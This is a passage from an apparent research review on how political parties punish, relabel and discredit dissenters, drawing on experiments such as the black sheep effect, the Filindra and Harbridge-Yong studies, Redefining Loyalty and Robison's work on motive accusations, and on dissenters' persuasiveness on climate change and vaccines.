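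The main limitation is the situations the studies used. These were *conceptual replications*, which test the same idea with new materials instead of repeating the original procedure. A conceptual replication can fail because the original finding is wrong or because the new materials lack something the effect requires. For example, a 19-year-old student may not think of young people as a group whose reputation needs defending against 50-year-olds. Bonetto and colleagues also did not preregister the studies (publicly record their plans beforehand), and they tested only the judgement of deviants, not the other half of the black sheep effect, the extra praise for good members.

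Two of the experiments tested whether Americans who identified more strongly with their country were harsher on the American brawlers. The relationship was either insignificant or the opposite of what the theory predicted.

### Weighing the two sets of results

In a meta-analysis, Bettencourt et al. (2015) tested subjective group dynamics using 536 effects from 136 studies published up to 2009. When bad behaviour broke the group's own norms, people rated a member of their own group 0.61 standard deviations lower than a comparable outsider. When the behaviour was bad but did not break a group norm, they rated the two about equally.

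The gap was even larger, 0.72 standard deviations, for behaviour that was neither good nor bad in itself but broke a group norm. Political dissent is often behaviour of this kind. For example, supporting a carbon tax is not misconduct, and a Republican voter who thinks the tax is a mistake may not hold that support against a Democrat.

The kind of norm Bonetto and colleagues used does not easily explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. Almost everybody disapproves of brawling, so the early experiments would predict no difference in how people judge American and Australian brawlers. But almost everybody also disapproves of deadly football riots, and the Belgian students were still harsher on Belgian hooligans. The brawl experiments closely resemble that study and had far more participants than many of the early experiments, yet they found no such difference.

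Small samples cannot explain the failure either, because even the smallest of the six experiments had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is smaller than the average Bettencourt et al. calculated. Bettencourt et al. looked for signs that unimpressive results had gone unpublished and found little cause for concern, but their check can miss a bias that affects large and small studies alike.

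Newer evidence suggests that the black sheep effect does exist in some situations. *(N)One of us but all of them!* (Khosrowtaj, Teige-Mocigemba and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments, with 437, 283 and 703 participants, in which Germans judged a man accused of rape. His name and nationality were either German or from a mainly Muslim country. The second and third showed the effect overall, especially when the experiment set the two groups against each other.

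The same participants judged German culture less harshly than the foreign man's culture. They could condemn the German as an individual without condemning Germans in general, much as the theory predicts. Another possible explanation is that some participants held back from condemning the foreigner because they did not want to seem prejudiced.

The black sheep effect therefore seems most likely when a member breaks a norm that the group considers its own, and it does not hold for groups in general. Political dissent meets that condition better than a brawl does, but neither the six failed replications nor the German experiments tested reactions to political dissent. The older literature probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

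### Criticising the leader of one's own party

The experiments by Filindra and Harbridge-Yong are much closer to politics. In each, partisans read about a leader of their own party who had violated a democratic norm. Another politician from the party then defended or criticised the leader, and participants rated both men.

In the first experiment, in October 2018, 734 Democrats and Republicans read about an invented governor who had pardoned a party insider convicted of breaking campaign finance law. The party's leader in the state assembly either said that the party stood by the decision or called it an affront to the party and the rule of law. The second experiment, that same month, repeated the story with 500 Republicans. In the version some of them read, Trump granted the pardon and Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, responded.

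A third experiment, in May 2019, used a more serious offence with 867 partisans: a governor ordered the police to investigate the private lives and finances of judges who had ruled against him. In the last experiment, in January 2020, just before Trump's first impeachment trial, 190 Republicans answered questions about an invented Republican senator who either sided with Trump or said he would vote against him. Trump was accused of making foreign aid conditional on damaging information about an opponent.

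The table gives average ratings from 0 to 1. The first number in each pair comes from people who read a defence of the leader, and the second from those who read criticism. "Same" means the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

| Offence and person responding | Warmth towards leader | Primary vote for leader | Warmth towards person responding | Primary vote for person responding |
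|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's pardon; assembly leader (both parties) | 0.35, 0.64 | 0.33, 0.34 (same) | 0.32, 0.31 (same) | 0.51, 0.50 (same) |
| Governor's pardon; assembly leader (Republicans) | 0.38, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.71 | 0.33, 0.32 (same) | 0.44, 0.50 (same) |
| Trump's pardon; McConnell (Republicans) | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.66 (same) | 0.52, 0.49 (same) |
| Investigation of judges; assembly leader (both parties) | 0.43, 0.38 | 0.42, 0.39 (same) | 0.45, 0.62 | 0.48, 0.62 |
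| Trump and foreign aid; ordinary senator (Republicans) | 0.77, 0.81 (same) | Not reported | 0.58, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.36 |

In the pardon experiments, criticism from inside the party made people view the leader more favorably. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong argue that this happens because the leader represents the party, so members feel an attack on him as an attack on the group and defend him. The effect was larger for the invented governor than for Trump, so affection for a particular man cannot be the whole explanation.

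Participants in the first experiment nevertheless considered criticism much more appropriate than loyalty (0.79 against 0.42). Of those who read the criticism, 67 percent said the critic served the party's interests and 62 percent said the governor embarrassed it. Yet they felt warmer towards the governor than people who had read the defence did, and no warmer towards the critic.

The bare statement that the party stood by the pardon may have looked like a cover-up and lowered the governor's ratings, in which case the criticism did not raise them. The comparison cannot rule this out because it had no group that rated the governor without seeing a response. But in the 2020 draft of their research, Filindra and Harbridge-Yong report a similar rally using a design that measured opinion before and after the response, which makes the cover-up explanation less likely.

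The critic gained only when the governor attacked the judges. In that case, warmth towards him was 0.17 higher than towards a loyalist, and primary support was 0.14 higher. The governor became a little less popular but did not clearly lose votes. In both this experiment and the first, Republicans responded less favourably to dissent than Democrats did.

The ordinary senator did worst. When he opposed Trump, support for him in a primary was 0.36, compared with 0.67 when he defended Trump, and participants considered him less loyal. His criticism had no detectable effect on opinions of Trump.

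The senator's case differed from those of McConnell and the assembly leaders in more than rank, so rank alone may not explain why the senator fared worse. The senator promised to vote against a real president in a real impeachment trial, and the sample was only 190 people, all Republicans. Any of these differences could have contributed. The same caution applies to the offence against the judges, which the researchers tested seven months after the pardon, on different people.

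### Mitt Romney and Mike Lee

Mitt Romney, a real senator, had much the same experience. He won 71 percent of the vote in Utah's 2018 Republican Senate primary. He became one of Trump's main Republican critics in late 2019, and in February 2020 he was the only Republican senator to vote to convict Trump. Filindra and Harbridge-Yong compared his standing in polls that year with that of Mike Lee, Utah's other Republican senator, who had not criticised Trump.

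| Favourable opinion among | Romney, March 2020 | Romney, October 2020 | Lee, March 2020 | Lee, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Republicans | 29% | 16% | 64% | 77% |
| Weak Republicans | 53% | 45% | 59% | 56% |

Both polls came after Romney's vote, so they do not show how much support he had already lost. A share of a primary vote is also not directly comparable with a favourability rating, and Romney and Lee differed in other ways. But between March and October, strong Republicans moved away from Romney and towards Lee, which would be unlikely if they were simply tired of both senators.

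Trump kept his support among Republicans. Gallup found that 89 percent approved of his performance in January 2017 and 93 percent in February 2020, after his first impeachment trial. Bill Clinton's approval among Democrats likewise rose during his presidency, although five House Democrats voted to impeach him.

These results fit poorly with costly credibility, which implies that criticism from inside the party should lower voters' opinion of the leader. That happened in only one of the four experiments. The theory could also suggest that voters would reward critics for telling the truth, or at least not punish them, but critics gained favor with voters in one experiment, neither gained nor lost it in two, and lost a lot of it in the fourth.

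The experiments do not refute the theory, because they compared a critic with a loyalist from the same party, whereas Baum and Groeling compared critics from different parties. A Republican's criticism could damage Trump more than a Democrat's and still be less useful to the critic than keeping quiet. Participants in the pardon experiments also seem to have accepted much of what the critic said, although they did not think better of him for saying it.

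### Candidates who are not quite orthodox

In *Partisan Affiliation and the Evaluation of Non-Prototypical Candidates*, Severson (2018) used a nationally representative survey experiment to study how partisans judge candidates whose views don't fit their party's, whom American activists call Republicans or Democrats "in name only". Partisans gave lower ratings to such candidates from their own party. Republicans and Democrats also differed less in their support for a candidate when the candidate's views did not fit the party's.

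In Severson's study, strong partisans did not consistently judge unorthodox candidates more harshly than weak partisans did. This contradicts the simplest version of the black sheep theory, in which those who care most about the group punish deviants most. It also differs from the Utah polls, where strong Republicans disliked Romney far more than weak ones did. One possible reason for this difference is that Severson's candidates were unorthodox, whereas Romney had tried to remove the party's leader from office, so strong Republicans may have been defending Trump more than Republican doctrine.

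Severson's result also shows that dissenters can lose support without a scandal, an impeachment or a powerful enemy. That fits the conjoint experiments by Mummolo and colleagues, in which candidates lost some support with each disagreement.

### Criticism from members and from outsiders

People usually accept criticism of their group more readily from a fellow member than from an outsider who says the same thing. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues called this the *intergroup sensitivity effect* in 2002. In their research, Australians who read negative remarks about Australia were tolerant when the speaker was Australian but became defensive when the speaker was foreign.

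*It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (University of Queensland, 2004) reports that foreign critics who had lived in Australia for years met as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. Listeners' reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive, which they assumed more readily of a fellow Australian.

The intergroup sensitivity effect can also change how people treat a critic. Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, ran five experiments with 787 participants, some of whom gave up money to punish critical comments from outsiders. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) reports the effect among Black, white and Latino students, and again among non-students.

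As with the black sheep effect, the early evidence for the intergroup sensitivity effect is weak. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) judge that most of the classic studies were too small to be reliable. They also point out that bystanders who belong to neither group disapprove when one group criticises another, so people may be defensive partly because they think it rude to criticise somebody else's country. Still, several research teams have now found the effect in different groups, and the evidence for it is stronger than for the black sheep effect.

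The two effects seem to contradict each other, since groups treat members more harshly than outsiders in one and more gently in the other. Ma (2019), in *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, tried to combine them in a single model. What the member has done explains much of the apparent conflict. Somebody who tells fellow Australians that they are too complacent is criticising the group but may seem to want it to improve, whereas a hooligan or an incompetent therapist has broken the group's norms and does nothing to help it.

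Political dissent can have elements of both constructive criticism and betrayal. Inglis presumably meant his carbon tax proposal as constructive criticism, but many Republicans seem to have seen it as a betrayal. An audience's view probably depends a good deal on how the dissenter speaks and what the party is fighting about at the time.

A Republican critic of Trump may get a better hearing from Republicans than a Democratic critic would, but still be much less popular with them than a Republican who defends him. The comparison with the defender is the more painful one for someone deciding whether to speak out, because the alternative is usually silence or loyalty.

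### When punishment is likelier

Low-ranking dissenters are probably more likely to be punished. The best evidence comes from another experiment by Filindra and Harbridge-Yong, in which criticizing Trump for sharing sensitive intelligence with Russia reduced support for an individual senator but not for the Republican leadership. They treat this result as suggestive. High-ranking dissenters can also be punished, as Liz Cheney was.

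Attacking the party's leader seems especially dangerous, judging by Romney's polling and the rally behind the governor. But Severson's candidates lost support without attacking anybody, so dissenters can be punished even when they don't criticize the leader. How much such criticism adds to the punishment is unknown, because none of these experiments compared an attack on the leader with an equally serious disagreement over policy.

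There is better evidence for the effect of active conflict with another group. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) found in three experiments that people were more open to criticism from members of their own group than from outsiders, but not when they felt that the group was under threat. The experiments did not show that people punished the critics. But American partisans feel threatened by the other party much of the time, especially before an election, so their dissenters may often lack the goodwill that the Australian critics in Hornsey's research received.

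Reminding people of the other group may not be enough to change their judgments. In their first experiment, Khosrowtaj and colleagues gave some participants a quiz with questions about Muslims and refugees before they read about the accused man. The quiz did not change how harshly they judged him.

The effect of criticizing in public is the least certain of the four, though there are good reasons to expect one. A member who raises a problem privately gives the group a chance to fix it without giving the other side something to quote, as criticism on television would. Coull and colleagues' embarrassed Christian would have had less to worry about if no Muslims had been watching. *Keeping it in-house* is about how the audience affects responses to criticism of a group, and Ma's model includes the presence of outsiders. But all the critics in Filindra and Harbridge-Yong's experiments spoke publicly,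 so the results cannot show whether a private objection would have been judged less harshly.

The people judging a dissenter also have an audience. In an experiment that Coull and colleagues describe, participants condemned a deviant member much more strongly when they had to answer for their judgement to their own group rather than to the other group. Party officials almost always answer to their own side, so some may denounce a dissenter more fiercely in public than in private.

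## How labels such as traitor and captured discredit a dissenter

Besides venting anger, denouncing a dissenter can convince listeners that he is no longer, or never was, a real member of the group. This *reclassification* gives them a reason to disregard what he said.

### How a member becomes an exception

In 2024, according to *Redefining Loyalty*, hundreds of former Republican staffers publicly endorsed Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president. Imagine a Republican voter who hears about one of them. He is surprised, because he expects Republicans to support their own candidate, so he looks for something about the staffer that would explain the endorsement. He learns that the staffer has lived in Washington for twenty years and comments on politics for a television network, and he decides that the staffer is a Washington insider and not a real Republican. He would expect Washington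 insiders to support Harris, so he learns nothing about either candidate from the endorsement and keeps his old view of Republicans.

Psychologists have studied most of these steps under the name *subtyping*. Carnaghi and Yzerbyt (2007), in *Subtyping and social consensus*, describe it as treating a group member who contradicts the group's stereotype as an exception and placing him outside the group. Deutsch and Fazio (2008), in *How subtyping shapes perception*, give the example of a very introverted lawyer. Someone who thinks of lawyers as outgoing is surprised by her and wonders why she is different. If she turns out to work full time for a human rights group, that seems to explain it. The person decides that human rights activists aren't like ordinary lawyers and stops counting her as evidence of what lawyers are like.

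In *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, Kunda and Oleson (1995) had participants read about people who contradicted a stereotype. Participants who learned nothing else about the person changed their view of the group, but those who had further details could use them to justify treating the person as an exception. A dissenter's opponents can give listeners a detail to use in the same way, as Trey Gowdy did when he portrayed Bob Inglis as a Washington insider.

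In their review of earlier research, Deutsch and Fazio report that people more readily set someone apart as an exception when she departs from the stereotype to an extreme degree or has a visible distinguishing feature, such as a style of dress. They also cite a 1983 study by the psychologists Weber and Crocker as showing that people who are untypical of the group are set apart more often. By this reasoning, Walter Jones should have been hard to set apart, given his district and his early enthusiasm for the war, while a retired official with a television contract should be much easier.

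It also matters whether the exceptions have something in common. Deutsch and Fazio tested this with a computer game in which players gained or lost points by choosing beans of different shapes with different numbers of speckles. Players first read that beans with many speckles were good. For some players, the bad speckled beans were all very oblong, while for others they came in every shape. Players shifted their attention from speckles to shape only when the exceptions shared a shape. The game did not involve politics, but voters may do something similar once Republican critics of Trump become a familiar type. They would then listen for signs that a speaker belongs to that type and give less weight to his being a Republican.

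People also adjust their judgements of others to suit the audience they expect to address. In the first of two studies by Carnaghi and Yzerbyt, participants read about a gay man who contradicted a negative stereotype, expecting to pass on their impressions to an audience. They considered him less typical of gay men when they thought the audience held that stereotype. In the second study, participants read about a Belgian who contradicted a stereotype of Belgians, and considered him less typical when an audience from their own group held the stereotype than when outsiders did. Their own views of Belgians also moved towards those of their group. A Republican who expects to discuss a Republican dissenter with others in the party may likewise be quicker to agree that the dissenter isn't one of them.

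These experiments measured what people thought about the group and how typical they considered the exception, but not whether people stopped believing what the exception said. This is the weak point in applying the research to politics, because the loss of belief is only a plausible inference.

Reclassifying a dissenter can also be reasonable. If a listener knows only that a man calls himself a Republican and has endorsed Harris, the endorsement is fair evidence that he is an unusual Republican. The same endorsement is much weaker evidence when the speaker has a long conservative record, as Inglis does. Listeners can test the reclassification by asking whether anybody doubted the speaker's membership before he dissented. If critics cite his twenty years in Washington but nobody objected to them before the endorsement, those years are probably not why the critics now think he isn't a Republican.

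### Republicans for Harris

Boston College psychologists Trystan Loustau and Liane Young studied reclassification among real voters in *Redefining Loyalty* (2026). They asked 3,000 Republicans on an online survey platform whom they supported for president, and 122 preferred Harris. In September 2024, about six weeks before the election, 89 of these dissenters completed the first survey, along with 340 Republicans who supported Trump and 294 Democrats. The researchers surveyed the three groups again in the week before the election and about two weeks after it.

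Participants rated how warmly they felt towards "Republicans for Harris" on a scale from −100 to 100. Trump supporters' average rating was well below zero. Their ratings of the dissenters and of Democrats differed by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. Democrats felt warmly towards the dissenters, but rated them 28 points lower than fellow Democrats. The dissenters rated Democrats 77 points higher than Trump-supporting Republicans.

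The researchers measured loyalty by asking how far people agreed that the dissenters were traitors, had betrayed their party and were "TRUE Republicans". On this six-point scale, the dissenters rated themselves 2.3 points more loyal than Trump supporters rated them. They also rated themselves 1.2 points more likely to support the party in future than Trump supporters rated them. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how Republican they were, they rated themselves 41 points higher than Trump supporters rated them.

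Like the dissenters themselves, Democrats still saw them as Republicans, and rated them 37 points more Republican than Trump supporters did. It was people on the dissenters' own side who had largely stopped seeing them as Republicans. The Democrats' ratings suggest that a Republican's endorsement of Harris could keep much of its surprise value among Democrats. But Democrats had a motive to see the dissenters as Republicans, since an endorsement from a real Republican is more useful to them than one from a convert.

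Trump supporters who saw the dissenters as more Republican or more loyal also felt warmer towards them. Expecting the dissenters to support Democrats again made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other opinions. A Trump supporter's own attachment to the Republican Party also made no clear difference, which fits Severson's results.

Many Republicans who endorsed Harris said they were putting country before party. How much this defence helped them seems to have depended on when people judged it. The table shows how many points warmer or colder people felt towards the dissenters when they rated them one standard deviation higher for putting country over party.

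| Survey | Trump supporters | Republicans for Harris | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before the election | 13 warmer | 16 warmer | 22 warmer |
| One week before | 10 colder | 21 colder | No clear difference |
| Two weeks after | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In September, putting country first counted in the dissenters' favour even among Trump supporters, but by the last week of the campaign it counted against them. The researchers suggest that the approaching vote made the other party seem more threatening, so people came to see the same behaviour as disloyalty.

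But the reversal is suspiciously large, since opinions seldom move so far in six weeks. In September, Trump supporters rated themselves 2.2 points above the dissenters for putting country over party. A week before the election, they rated themselves 2.6 points below the dissenters, on a scale of six points. The dissenters' view of themselves relative to Trump supporters also reversed. A scoring mistake in the second survey could produce a similar pattern, although there is no direct evidence of one, and the Democrats' result disappeared instead of reversing. Somebody should repeat the study around another election before campaigners rely on this finding.

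The number of dissenters also fell from 89 in the first survey to 51 in the second and 43 in the third, and only 32 completed all three. Those who remained were similar in age and sex to those who started, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly they felt about the election.

The design is also correlational, so it cannot show that calling people traitors makes others dislike them. Trump supporters may have disliked the dissenters first and called them disloyal as a result. And the participants judged a category of voters rather than a person making an argument. The study provides good evidence that many Republicans had stopped regarding these dissenters as part of their own side, but little evidence about whether they would have listened to one.

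### What each label alleges

People who want to discredit a dissenter often use more than one label. They may call the dissenter a traitor, to allege disloyalty, or a convert, to allege that the dissenter now belongs to the other side. Calling the dissenter captured is a *capture charge*, the accusation that a speaker's message serves a funder, an employer or the opposing side. Unlike a convert, who shares the other side's beliefs, a captured speaker may not believe the message.

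Some of these charges are true, and different evidence bears on each:

| Label | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Traitor | The speaker broke a promise to their own side or set out to damage it | The speaker raised the problem privately first and still works for the side on other matters |
| Convert | The speaker's views on unrelated issues have moved to the other side too | The speaker still agrees with their own side on most issues |
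| Captured | The speaker took the position after the money or job arrived, or changed it when the funder's interests changed | The speaker held the position beforehand, or kept it at the cost of the money or job |

*Traitor* is the harshest of the three labels but gives an outsider the least reason to doubt the message. An accuser who uses it hasn't said that the dissenter is wrong. Only a member can betray a group, so the accuser also concedes that the dissenter belonged to it, and usually that the criticism hurt. According to the theory of costly credibility, both are reasons to believe the dissenter.

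Members of a dissenter's own side may not clearly distinguish being a traitor from not being a true member. In *Redefining Loyalty*, people who called the dissenters traitors also tended to deny that they were true Republicans, so the researchers combined these answers into a single measure. A separate measure covered whether the dissenters were likely to become Democrats and whether they would vote for liberal policies. Participants apparently could consider someone a traitor without expecting that person to become a Democrat.

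Calling a dissenter a traitor is also partly a moral judgement, and his motives affect it. In the seven experiments of *Standing on principle*, participants read about a person who had to take sides when a friend came into conflict with an acquaintance. They consistently excused people who opposed a friend on moral principle. The participants were judging stories about friendships and had not been let down themselves, so a party's voters may be less forgiving. But the result suggests why critics so often question a dissenter's motives. If people will forgive disloyalty based on principle, critics need to show that he did not act on principle.

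Whether a dissenter is a convert is easier to check, because politicians leave a record. Inglis kept campaigning for free-market policies after his defeat, which a convert to the Democrats would be unlikely to do. If a dissenter instead adopts the other party's views on taxes, abortion and guns within a few months, listeners have good reason to expect further agreement with that party and to find it less informative.

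Even a true conversion doesn't cancel what the speaker said before it. The change of mind is itself some evidence about the issue if the speaker switched sides because of what they learned about it, but very little if they switched over a personal quarrel and took up the new side's opinions afterwards.

Capture is the hardest charge to settle because funders look for people who already agree with them, so a payment can follow from a position as easily as cause it. It helps to know whether the position came before the payment and what the speaker does when the funder's interests change. Occasionally speakers reveal their motives, as Dave Reichert did when he explained in the leaked recording that he had cast some of his environmental votes to protect his seat. His motive wasn't a payment, but a listener who had taken those votes as proof of conviction should have reconsidered. The same questions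 about timing and incentives apply to AI, where critics suspect some conservatives of serving their donors and some company insiders of serving their employers.

A dissenter who really has been captured has an interest in making their claim whether or not it is true. The claim is therefore weak evidence, but that doesn't make it false. Listeners should go back to what they believed before, or look for someone without that interest who has examined the question.

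### Why accusations about motives work

Politicians who do something unpopular usually explain themselves, and earlier research found that this often helps. One politician said he hoped voters would respond, "I disagree with your vote, but I understand why you did it". Robison (2022), in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?*, examined what happens when someone else offers a less flattering explanation. In 2016, for example, Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina said his proposal to change Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, would benefit them financially. His opponent said it would benefit insurance companies that had donated to Burr.

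Robison ran three preregistered experiments in the United States, with 1,816, 1,611 and 1,214 participants. The first two used invented state legislators, and the third used two real senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, and Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. Some participants read only what the politician had done, some also read the politician's explanation, and some read all of this and an accusation about the politician's real motive. They then rated the politician from 0 to 10.

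| Politician and action | Politician's explanation | Accusation | Did the explanation alone improve ratings? | With the accusation added, were ratings worse than with no explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legislator; voted to cut school funding in the district | It would share money more fairly across the state | Campaign donors would profit | Yes | Yes |
| Invented legislator; cast the deciding vote for higher electricity prices | Prices would otherwise rise more later | The electricity company was dangling donations | No | Yes |
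| Gillibrand; moved from gun rights to gun control | She had met families of victims | Political opportunism | Yes | No clear difference |
| Corker; moved from opposing to supporting tax cuts | They could bring investment to Tennessee | A provision in the bill benefited him financially | No | Yes |

In all four cases, participants who read the accusation rated the politician lower than those who read only the explanation. In three of them, the politician did worse than if he had offered no explanation and nobody had questioned his motives. Robison argues that suspicion makes people stop and compare the rival explanations, and that many prefer the selfish one because they already think of politicians as selfish.

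The accuser did not need to be very credible. In the first two experiments, accusations did more harm when they came from teachers or neutral experts than from political rivals, but a rival's accusation still eliminated the benefit of the explanation in the first experiment. In the second, an accusation from a member of the politician's own party lowered his ratings even though the accuser was trailing him in a primary and had an obvious reason to attack him. In both experiments, people from the politician's own party also lowered their ratings, even when the less credible source made the accusation.

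None of the accusers had to prove their charges. The man who attacked the electricity vote said he was "sure" that the company had been holding out the prospect of donations. The fact that a capture charge succeeds is therefore poor evidence for it, and a rival has an incentive to make one whether or not it is true. Checking the charge against Corker would have meant finding out whether he knew about the provision when he changed his mind.

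Accusers can also have surprise value. Democrats reacted more strongly to the accusation against Corker when it came from a conservative source than when it came from a liberal one. Robison cautiously suggests that they may have found a conservative more believable because he was attacking his own side. A party that wants to discredit a dissenter might therefore do best to find an accuser whom people would expect to defend him.

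These experiments measured opinions of the politician and did not involve dissenters. Gillibrand and Corker had both moved towards their own party's position, so ambition was an easy explanation. Ambition is a harder charge to make when a politician takes a position that is likely to lose him his seat. It would have been hard to accuse Inglis of supporting a carbon tax to get ahead in South Carolina after he lost the 2010 primary. But once a dissenter has a new job, an award or a book to sell, an accuser can point to those, even if the dissenter expected none of them when he first spoke.

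## Whether a dissenter can still persuade their own side

People can accept a dissenter's argument without forgiving him for making it, as participants in Filindra and Harbridge-Yong's pardon experiments seem to have done. So a dissenter who loses a primary or is called a "traitor" may still have persuaded some people on his own side.

To test whether dissenters can persuade their own side, researchers give people the same argument, attribute it to different speakers and compare opinions afterwards. Many of these experiments are about Republicans and climate change, and their results conflict.

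### The same words from a Republican and a Democrat

*Full of Hot Air?* (Zhou, 2016) reports an experiment that used a fictional former congressman, Jay Goreham, who wants the government to act on climate change. The experiment ran from late February to early March 2014 and included 476 Republicans and independents who leaned Republican (478 according to the published article).

Most participants read one of eight versions of a paragraph in which Goreham, introduced as a former Republican or Democratic congressman, warned that climate change threatened the economy, national security, the world's poor, or coastal cities in the path of storms like Hurricane Sandy. A control group read only that climate change was a much-discussed issue. Zhou borrowed key phrases from real public figures. The economic version quoted Bob Inglis, who argued that fixing distortions in the energy market would serve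 both the climate and free enterprise.

Participants then said whether the government should immediately raise taxes on big emitters, whether it should regulate them more, and whether government action was the best way to deal with the problem. Zhou combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 18, on which the control group averaged 8.6. The table shows how much the other groups' averages differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

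| Goreham's argument | Goreham as a Republican | Goreham as a Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| National security | −2.5* | −2.3* |
| The world's poor | −0.2 | −2.4* |
| Natural disasters | −0.5 | −0.5 |

None of the eight versions raised support for government action. Average support was 1.3 points lower among participants who read any of them than in the control group, a difference that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.073). The drop was 3.2 points, and clearly significant, among the roughly one-third of participants who were very interested in politics. Support hardly changed among the rest.

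Zhou interprets this as a *backfire effect*, in which people mentally argue against an unwelcome message and end up more certain of their original opinion. A 2016 Duke University press release, *Polarization may cause climate communication to backfire*, said that all eight versions had backfired, although only three of the eight differences were significant.

The comparison between the two columns matters more for a dissenter. Averaged over the four arguments, support was 1.2 points below the control group with the Republican Goreham and 1.5 points below with the Democratic one, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhou found no clear sign that Republicans either rewarded or punished the Republican Goreham for speaking against his party's line. With the argument borrowed from Inglis, the Republican did a little worse than the Democrat, though this too could be chance.

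Each group had only about 53 people, so Zhou could have missed a real advantage of about a point for the Republican. The evidence for backfire is even weaker. All eight comparisons used the same control group, so if that group was unusually keen on government action, every message would seem to have backfired. The questions were also a poor test of the economic argument, because a Republican who liked Inglis's free-market reasoning could still reject new taxes and regulations. This can't explain everything, since the politically interested participants also became less willing to take personal action, such as signing a petition or changing their habits.

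Later research found that backfire effects are rare. Zhou had cited a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some factual corrections strengthened the false beliefs they were meant to remove. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that backfired. Those were corrections rather than calls to action like Goreham's, so the results don't directly refute Zhou's. But they make it more likely that his negative numbers came from chance or an odd control group. Goreham's appeals failed to persuade, but there is little evidence that they did harm.

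It is also unclear whether the failure was Goreham's. Stanford GSB's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* reports that a research team tested well-known ways of talking about climate change and found only modest effects. One paragraph from a stranger, whatever their party, may be too little to change anyone's mind on such a familiar issue.

Zhou suggested that climate advocates might do better with Democrats and independents. If the fear of backfire is exaggerated, following that advice could mean neglecting Republicans who might be persuaded. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* that people put less effort into reaching climate sceptics when they expect to fail.

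### When the party itself seems to have moved

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland got a more encouraging result in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (2019). In July 2018 they recruited 1,850 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Everybody read an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. One version warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires, and the other warned of mass migration and wars over land or water. The researchers attributed each version to Republican Party leaders, Democratic Party leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or nobody in particular.

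Republicans who read the environmental warning from Republican leaders were more convinced that climate change threatens the environment and that scientists agree about the human cause than Republicans who read it without a source. They were perhaps also more willing to support laws promoting renewable energy (p = 0.09). When Republican leaders gave the security warning, Republicans became less likely to think that politics drives climate research, by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders gave the environmental warning, Republicans became more suspicious of the research and more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax.

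Military leaders made people in general more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security. Democrats contributed to that effect, so it isn't evidence that officers persuade Republicans in particular. Climate scientists did not have this effect when they gave the security warning, which was outside their field, and people became less sure that climate change was happening.

These results call for some caution, because Bolsen and colleagues could make 56 comparisons among Republicans alone (seven outcomes, two warnings and four kinds of source), and five or six would pass at the 10 percent level by chance. But chance would not usually produce such a sensible pattern, with Republican leaders helping and Democratic leaders hurting.

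Bolsen and colleagues suggest that Republican leaders may have been persuasive because their message was surprising or seemed to harm their own interests, as the theory of costly credibility holds. A simpler explanation is that leaders have a large say in their party's position. A Republican who reads that "Republican Party leaders" want action on climate change may conclude that the party's position has changed and go along with it, without needing to work out how the statement harmed the leaders.

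Endorsements from Republican leaders can make Republicans more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,480 people. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse the vaccine, including Donald Trump in a video of a speech. Others saw an endorsement from Democrats or a neutral message. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw the Republican endorsement reported a 5.7 percent higher intention to get vaccinated than those who saw the neutral message, and 7 percent higher than those who saw the Democratic one. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated.

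Pink and colleagues traced the gain to how much participants thought Republican politicians would want them to get the vaccine. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans?* (2021) that respondents followed the Republican cues "because they would do what they were told." Someone who follows a leader for that reason would presumably have followed him in the other direction too, and isn't giving his words extra weight because they go against his interest.

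The vaccine studies by Larsen and colleagues and *Endorsements vs. information* showed that such endorsements work better on some people than on others. *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that a partisan endorsement helped among people whose beliefs already fitted it. A scientific message was more effective overall than partisan ones in May, but it had no significant effect on Republicans in the October repeat of the survey.

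Research on climate policy also fits the idea that people follow their party. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, asked Americans in 2014 to judge a plan supposedly proposed in Congress. Some read about a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit carbon. Others read about a carbon tax that returned the money to the public, much like Inglis's. Democrats and Republicans supported either plan more when it came from their own party.

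Van Boven and colleagues also describe a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. Students read about a generous or a harsh welfare policy supported by 95 percent of one party's members in the House of Representatives and 10 percent of the other's. Conservative students favoured whichever policy most Republicans supported, even the generous one. They opposed a policy if most Democrats and a tenth of Republicans supported it.

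That last result is discouraging for dissenters, because a tenth of House Republicans would be about twenty people, far more than the eight who voted for the Waxman–Markey climate bill, and even they did not overcome the opposition. They may have softened it somewhat, but Cohen could not tell, because he did not test a policy that no Republican supported.

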